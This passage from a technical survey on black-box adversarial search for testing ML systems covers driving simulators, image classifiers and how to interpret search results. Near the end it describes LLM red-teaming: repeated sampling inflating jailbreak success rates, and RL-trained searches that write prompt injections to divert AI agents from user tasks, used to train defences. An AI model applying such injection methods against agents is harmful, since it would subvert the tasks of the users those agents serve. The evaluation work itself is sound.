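The untrained policy, which picks tokens at random, scored almost twice as high as the evolutionary search. Manu and colleagues also used somewhat different sampling settings for the two searches, so length may not explain the whole gap. The rise from 0.91 to 2.04 is the fair measure of what PPO learned. This gain is large, but it doesn't show that PPO beats evolutionary search, because no one ran the evolutionary search on longer inputs.

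The methods also used different numbers of queries. The evolutionary search used about 10,000 per run. Manu and colleagues give no total for PPO, but they say training it takes substantially more resources. Their training schedule reaches its last stage only after 35,000 episodes, each with at least one query, so a full run would take at least 3.5 times as many queries as the evolutionary search.

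### Tree search against a trained policy in driving

PPO's ability to assign credit to single steps should matter most when a failure takes a long sequence of actions, as in tests of self-driving cars. The crosswalk study by Corso and colleagues used adaptive stress testing to search for the most likely sequence of pedestrian movements and sensor errors that ends in a collision. Unlikely movements and errors lower the score, so a score closer to zero means a more plausible collision.

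In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) compared two search methods, Monte Carlo tree search and a neural-network policy trained with TRPO, PPO's forerunner. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of action sequences and extends the branches that have scored well. They counted the simulator steps each method used.

| Scenario | Steps, tree search (one run) | Steps, trained policy | Score, tree search | Score, trained policy |
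|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the middle of the car's lane | 4.9 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from it | 0.02 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 16.1 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

The collisions the policy found were more plausible than those tree search found in all three scenarios. Part of the gap comes from small sensor errors that tree search could not eliminate and that add up over a run. With those errors set to zero, tree search's scores improve to −71, −15 and −104, which are still worse than the policy's.

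The policy's advantage in efficiency is less clear than Koren and colleagues suggest. They write that it needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search did, but they multiplied the average for tree search by 100 to represent the repeated runs needed for confidence in its results. Even after this multiplication, the policy used 43% as many steps as tree search in the second scenario. For single runs, as in the table, the policy was about six times as efficient in the first scenario and 16 times in the third, but it needed 43 times as many steps in the second. In that scenario, the pedestrian walks into the car's path without any unusual behaviour, so almost any search finds a collision quickly.

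The two methods also had unequal access to the simulator's state. The policy observed the positions and speeds of the pedestrians relative to the car, while tree search knew only which actions it had already taken. The comparison therefore shows the combined value of training a policy and observing the state.

### Long sequences without a guiding reward

Both searches in that study received the same hint as in the work by Corso and colleagues, a smaller penalty when a run ended close to the car. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) tests searches without this hint. It compares a policy trained with PPO to tree search and to Go-Explore, a method designed for problems where rewards are rare.

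Go-Explore keeps an archive of the points it has reached. In this version, a point is a step number together with a rounded version of the action taken there. The search repeats these steps:

1. Pick a point from the archive, favouring those with high estimated value and few earlier visits.
2. Replay the recorded actions that led to it.
3. Continue from there with random actions.
4. Add any new points to the archive, and replace an old one if the new route to it is shorter or scores better.

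The search returns to promising points before it explores, so it doesn't have to rediscover a long sequence from the start each time. This works only if replaying the same actions leads to the same situation, which is true of a simulator with fixed random seeds but not of a service that samples its answers.

Each method had 100 iterations with a batch size of 500.

| Scenario | Distance hint | Steps | PPO | Tree search | Go-Explore |
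|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | 50 | Found failures, with the best score | Found failures | Found failures, with the worst score |
| Medium | No | 50 | Found none | Found failures, with the best score | Found failures |
| Hard | No | 100 | Found none | Found none | Found failures |

PPO fails without the hint because, until the policy finds a collision, the rewards for different runs differ only in the penalties for unlikely actions. Each update therefore makes the policy behave more normally, which leads it away from collisions if they require unusual behaviour. A better critic can't correct this, because the reward itself favours normal behaviour.

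The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the hint. In the easy scenario the pedestrian also started closer to the car's lane, and average behaviour was enough to cause a collision, so PPO might have found that failure without any hint. The PPO settings were also unhelpful for exploration, with no entropy bonus and a clip range of 1, which allows ratios between 0 and 2. The medium and hard scenarios give a cleaner comparison because they differ only in the length of a time step. The hard one needs twice as many actions to cover the same period, and that was enough to make tree search fail.

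PPO was more useful for improving failures that another method had found. Koren and Kochenderfer started its training from the last step of a recorded failure and moved the starting point back step by step, so the policy began close to a collision and had only a little more to learn each time. This produced more plausible failures in every case they tried, including the hard scenario. In the easy scenario, the failures from tree search and from PPO itself ended up close to zero, the best possible score. The extra training used batches ten times as large as the original search, so part of the improvement may come from the larger budget.

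An evaluator can divide the work the same way, first using a search that explores widely to find failures, then using PPO to look for more likely or more severe versions of them.

### Fifty simulator runs

All these driving searches assume that simulator steps run quickly. When a single run takes tens of seconds, an evaluator may have time for only a few dozen, far too few to train a PPO policy. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case for systems trained by reinforcement learning, such as a self-parking car. Such a system has already run through thousands of episodes in training, and the training log records each one step by step.

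DreamTest uses the log to train a world model, a network that predicts how an episode unfolds. Given a new test, such as a parking layout, the network generates several episodes and estimates how likely the system is to fail. A search tries thousands of tests on the network and sends only the 50 most promising to the real simulator. Earlier methods fit a simpler model that predicts success or failure directly from the description of the test.

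Xu and colleagues gave every method 50 simulator runs and repeated each experiment ten times. They counted only new failures, because searches that start from failures in the log can easily return those failures again. The table gives the best combination of prediction model and search for each approach.

| System under test | New failures, DreamTest | New failures, best rival | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
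| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 0.019 |
| Walking humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | 0.10 |
| Driving from camera images | 12.2 | 6.8 | 0.005 |

The gain for the humanoid is not statistically significant. For parking, both approaches were far better than random tests, which found an average of 0.5 failures in 50 runs. For driving, Xu and colleagues reran the finished system on tracks from the log, and it failed on 12.8% of them, so 50 tracks picked at random would produce about six failures. By that measure, the best earlier method was, surprisingly, barely better than chance, and DreamTest roughly doubled the number of failures found.

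The equal budget of 50 runs covers only the final check. The logs contained between 5,099 and 12,000 episodes, which the system's developer can get without extra runs but an outside evaluator can't. DreamTest and the competing methods with a prediction model all learned from the same logs, so the comparison between them is fair. None of the competing methods used PPO to search, so the study doesn't show how well PPO would do if trained inside the world model.

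Xu and colleagues also found that some logged failures no longer happen, because the system kept learning after each entry. When they reran the logged tests on the finished system, 2% to 10% of the outcomes changed. This affects any search that relies on old results, so an evaluator should rerun every recorded failure on the current version before counting it.

### Which method to try first

The recommendations below rest on few direct comparisons, and many of the studies tested only two or three models.

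| Conditions | Try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A few images, with scores | Square Attack | It needs no training and is fast on most images |
| A few images, with a high price per query | A single-step search that reuses old queries, such as RIBA | It needed the fewest queries on CIFAR-10, though results on ImageNet were mixed |
| Scores and a similar model to practise on | A search guided by the substitute, such as MCG | These searches led the largest benchmark |
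| Labels only | CISA with a substitute model, RayS without one | Each led its group in the same benchmark |
| Thousands of similar images, where errors found in training also count | PPO with an enforced distortion limit | It had a small average lead over Square at equal distortion |
| Text inputs | An untrained policy and an evolutionary search with the same length limit, then PPO | PPO improved greatly on random text, but it has not had a fair test against evolution |
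| A fast simulator and a reward that shows progress | PPO | It found the most plausible failures when it had a distance hint |
| A long sequence, no guiding reward and a simulator that can replay actions | Go-Explore, then PPO to improve the failures | Only Go-Explore found failures over 100 steps |
| A slow simulator and a log of the system's training | A learned world model, such as DreamTest | It found the most new failures in 50 runs |

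## Deciding what a finished search shows

With any search method, one confirmed failure proves that the model under test can err that badly, so the worst error found is a lower bound on the worst error possible. A search that finds no failures proves much less, because a better search might have found some.

### Combining searches into one lower bound

Running several searches raises the lower bound, provided the evaluator combines them input by input. In *New CleverHans Feature*, Goodfellow (2018) recommends counting an input as a failure if any search succeeds on it, before averaging over the inputs. The common alternative is to compute a success rate for each search and report the highest. If 100 searches each fool the model on a different one of 100 images, the highest success rate is 1%, although the model fails on every image.

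Recent work still treats the highest success rate of any single attack as the worst case. Javeri and colleagues tested their score-altering defence against two adapted versions of Square Attack, which succeeded on 24% and 30% of images, and gave 30% as the worst case. The share of images fooled by at least one version could be as high as 54% if no image was fooled by both.

### How much an empty search proves

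*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a test of the search. The evaluator modifies the model so that it certainly has adversarial inputs, then runs the same search on it. If the search misses these inputs, its failure to find any in the original model is only weak evidence that it has none. With only black-box access, an evaluator can get a similar effect by passing the search's queries through a program that returns wrong answers for a small set of allowed inputs and the model's own answers for the rest.

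The share of planted errors that a search finds can help an evaluator judge how much it means when the search finds no natural ones. Say the evaluator believes there is a 50% chance that some allowed change to an image makes the model err. If the search finds 20% of planted errors, finding no natural ones lowers that chance only to 44%. If it finds 95% of planted errors, the chance falls to about 5%. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so the true chance is probably higher than these figures.

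The evaluator can say something more exact about the policy. Freeze it, draw $n$ fresh samples and query the model with each. If the true failure rate under this policy is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac3n$$

If 1,000 samples from the trained policy produce no failures, the failure rate under that policy is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Samples from training don't count towards the 1,000, because the policy was still changing.

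This bound does not rule out failures on inputs that the policy rarely draws. If the policy draws a harmful input once in a million samples, 1,000 samples will miss it 99.9% of the time. The bound also requires independent samples. An evaluator who draws 50 changes for each of 20 images has 1,000 samples but has tested only 20 images. Even if no sample fails, the share of images on which 50 draws would find a failure could be as high as 14%.

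### Testing the worst inputs again

When the model's outputs are noisy, the highest error in the log is partly due to luck. If 1,000 inputs all have the same true error, the highest measured error exceeds it by 3.24 standard deviations of the noise on average, or about 0.32 if the standard deviation is 0.1. If the true errors also vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest measured error is about 0.46 above the average, and half of that difference is due to noise.

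The remedy is to query the chosen input again and report only the new results. Averaging 25 new queries reduces the noise from 0.1 to 0.02. If an evaluator re-tests the top 20 inputs and picks the worst, this brings back a small bias of up to about 0.04, so the reported figure should come from another set of new queries on the selected input alone.

If the model samples its answers, a failure that doesn't recur on the next query can still be real. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an input with a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. They found a published comparison that counted the best of 392 answers for one method and a single answer for the other. A fair report gives the success rate per attempt as well as the rate over many attempts.

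Repetition alone can account for much of a high success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered test requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, using settings that made its answers vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study reported 88% for the best of 17 specialised methods, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, any search that reports its best of many attempts needs a control that repeats the unaltered requests the same number of times.

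Errors by the judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer is a failure, also distort the rate. If $\alpha$ is the true failure rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. With a true rate of 1%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the measured rate is 5.85%, and about 85% of the recorded failures are false. If people can't check every failure, a judge that the search did not train against should.

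### Turning failures into a failure rate

A policy that causes an error with half its samples does not show that the model errs half the time in ordinary use. Importance sampling can estimate the ordinary rate from the policy's samples. It weights each failure by how likely the input is in ordinary use, $p(x)$, compared with how likely the policy was to draw it, $q(x)$:

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,F(x_i)$$

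$F$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average if the policy gives some probability to every failure that can happen in ordinary use. But the weights, like PPO's probability ratios, can be extremely uneven. Suppose a model has only two kinds of failure.

| | Probability in ordinary use | Probability under the policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A | 0.01% | 50% | 0.0002 |
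| Failure B | 0.09% | 0.001% | 90 |

The true failure rate is 0.1%. In about 99% of tests with 1,000 samples, failure B never comes up and the estimate is about 0.01%, a tenth of the true rate. In the other 1%, B usually comes up once and the estimate is about 9%. When B is missing, every recorded failure has the same weight, so nothing in the data looks unstable. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, warn that the weights in a sample cannot rule out important failures that the sample missed.

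They split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\mu^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the true failure rate and $r$ is the share of the policy's samples that are failures. $\chi^2$ measures how much the mix of failures under the policy differs from the mix in ordinary use, and it is zero if the two match. In the example, the first term in the brackets is about 1 and the second is about 81,000. Sampling ordinary inputs would give 999 and 0. The policy therefore finds failures 500 times as often as ordinary sampling, but its estimate of the failure rate has 81 times the variance.

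A PPO policy trained only to maximize reward tends to narrow in this way, so by itself it is a poor tool for estimating rates. One protection is to draw half the samples from ordinary use and half from the policy, and to use the mixture's probabilities in the weights. No weight can then exceed 2. In the example, this lowers the variance, but it is still 1.8 times that of ordinary sampling.

Yang and colleagues instead train a sampling distribution to find failures in roughly the proportions in which they ordinarily occur. They apply it to a language model's random answers to a fixed input. For events rarer than one in ten million on the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates from 128 samples were within a factor of about 16 of the truth, averaged over events. That is a wide margin, but ordinary sampling would need more than ten million answers, on average, to see such an event once.

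All of this requires knowing $p(x)$. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) lists this as a drawback of importance sampling over inputs, along with estimates of zero when the search finds no triggering input. Photographs altered pixel by pixel may have no sensible $p(x)$. The evaluator can then report how often the search succeeds, but not how often users will encounter the failure.

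### A robot that fails once in 2,800 runs

A simulator makes the method easier to use because the evaluator defines ordinary conditions. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, measured how often a simulated four-legged robot fails on uneven ground, for example by falling or getting stuck. A small network scored the risk of 10,000 possible bumps and dips. The test program chose the riskier ones more often and recorded the probability of each choice.

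The weighted results of 119,990 risk-guided runs gave an estimated base failure rate of 0.000358, or one failure in about 2,800 ordinary runs. At that rate, 119,990 ordinary runs would have produced about 43 failures. An improved controller succeeded in 681 of the risk-guided runs where the original controller had failed, so the original failed at least 681 times. Its unweighted failure rate was therefore at least 0.57%, about 16 times the weighted estimate.

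The weights of the steps in a multi-step test multiply. If the program makes the chosen terrain 1.3 times as likely as usual at each of 30 steps, the run's weight is about 0.0004, while a run with ordinary terrain has a weight of 1. The test program therefore returns to ordinary sampling when the accumulated weight reaches a limit.

He, Tian and colleagues also used importance sampling for 50 trials with a real robot arm. They report the effective sample size,

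$$\frac{\big(\sum_i W_i\big)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}$$

where $W_i$ is the weight of trial $i$. It came to 12.44, so the weights were about as uneven as if 12 trials had counted equally and the rest not at all. The estimated failure rate was 11.15%, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. They computed the interval by resampling the 50 trials, which means it can't account for kinds of failure that never occurred in them.

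### Defences that hide errors from a search

A low success rate can also come from a defence that disrupts the search without correcting the classifier's errors. Bakos and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training PPO against three traffic-sign classifiers under four conditions. The policy saw only the label, all the true scores, only the top score, or the true top score with random values for the other classes. The random values never changed the label, so any input that fooled the classifier without them also fooled it with them.

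The random scores slowed the search early on. By the end of training, the success rates under the four conditions were within one or two percentage points of each other, at roughly 73%, 74% and 83% for the three classifiers. On one type of sign, the search succeeded up to 30 points more often with random scores than with labels alone. This result is less certain, because the study used one fixed seed and compared 43 types of sign on three classifiers. The reward did not use the scores. If it had, the random scores would probably have hurt the search more.

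*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) argues that randomness affecting the label can make a deployed defence less secure than a deterministic version, and that removing it makes robustness easier to evaluate. An attacker who can retry an input needs only one wrong label, which an evaluator who tries each input once may miss.

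The gradient confusion defence, which Javeri and colleagues proposed in October 2026, misleads a search without using randomness. For each query, it uses the model's gradients to choose scores that slope away from the direction that would cause an error, while limiting the total change to the scores. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, it reduced the success rate of Square Attack with an $L_2$ limit and 1,000 queries from 88% to 4%.

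Because this defence never changes the top label, the same inputs fool the classifier with and without it. The fall from 88% to 4% therefore measures how much harder it is to find those inputs using the scores. Averaging repeated queries removes random noise, but it doesn't help here because every repeat returns the same misleading scores.

A label-only search is the natural follow-up, since it ignores the scores that this defence changes. Javeri and colleagues tested only score-based searches in their main experiments. An evaluator using PPO can remove the scores from both the state and the reward, or switch to a label-only method such as RayS. Either option may need more queries. The table shows the expected results if the defence leaves labels unchanged and the label-only search is strong enough.

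| Reason for the low success rate | Scores when a query is repeated | Effect of averaging scores | Label-only search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has few errors | Same | None | Finds few errors |
| Randomised scores | Different | Success rises | Finds many errors |
| Gradient confusion | Same | None | Finds many errors |

The evaluator can also collect inputs that fool a similar, undefended model and try each on the model under test. This takes one query per input and doesn't depend on the scores. If both checks find nothing, a hidden weakness is less likely but still can't be ruled out.

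### More successful inputs and a weaker defence

The number of failures a search finds may be a poor measure of its value to developers, who often train a model on those failures. In November 2026, He, Wang and colleagues tested this in *PIPETTE* with AI agents that read outside data, such as emails and web pages. Two existing search methods, RL-Hammer and PISmith, used GRPO to write text that would make an agent abandon the user's task for another one. The researchers then trained the agents on the successful texts and tested them with three attacks not used in training.

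On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of training tasks and collected 7,132 successful texts, while RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33.39% and collected 4,282. But after one agent was trained on each set of texts with reinforcement learning, the strongest of the three new attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against the agent trained on PISmith's texts and 27.5% of the time against the one trained on RL-Hammer's.

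PISmith's data led to the weaker defence in three of four combinations of model and training method. This is thin evidence, because each test had only 40 tasks. The largest gap was 19 successes against 11, which would have a p-value of about 0.06 if the two sets of results were independent. The other three gaps were one or two tasks each. The results show that more successful inputs don't guarantee a better defence, but not that they usually make it worse.

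He, Wang and colleagues attribute the result to searches that reuse a few strategies. They had one language model describe the strategies in each successful text and another rate how fully the strategies found so far accounted for one of the new attacks. For RL-Hammer, this rating levelled off at about 0.20 out of 1 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's also did not keep rising. PIPETTE, their own method, gives extra reward to a successful text if known strategies don't account for it, and its rating reached about 0.60.

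Attacks succeeded least often against agents trained on PIPETTE's texts in all four combinations, at rates from 2.5% to 20%. But PIPETTE also collected the most texts and sampled them differently, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety. An agent can also resist attacks by doing less work. Supervised training on RL-Hammer's texts lowered Qwen3-4B's success on ordinary tasks from 62% to 49%, so a test of a defence has to include ordinary tasks.

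### What a report of a search must state

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) offers a longer checklist for evaluations, and warns that following it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete one. For a black-box search, a reader needs at least the following:

- The version of the model, what each query returned, and whether repeated queries gave the same answer.
- The starting inputs, the changes allowed, and how the evaluator checked that each failure was valid.
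- The query limit per input and the total number of queries, including those for training and tuning.
- What counted as a success, how many attempts each input had, and how often the judge was wrong.
- The number of training seeds, and the results of an untrained policy and a gradient-free search with the same budget.
- The error rate of each reported failure on fresh queries, and how varied the failures were.
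- For any estimate of ordinary failure rates, the assumed distribution of inputs, the confidence interval and the effective sample size.
- For an empty search, the share of planted errors it found and the result of a label-only search.
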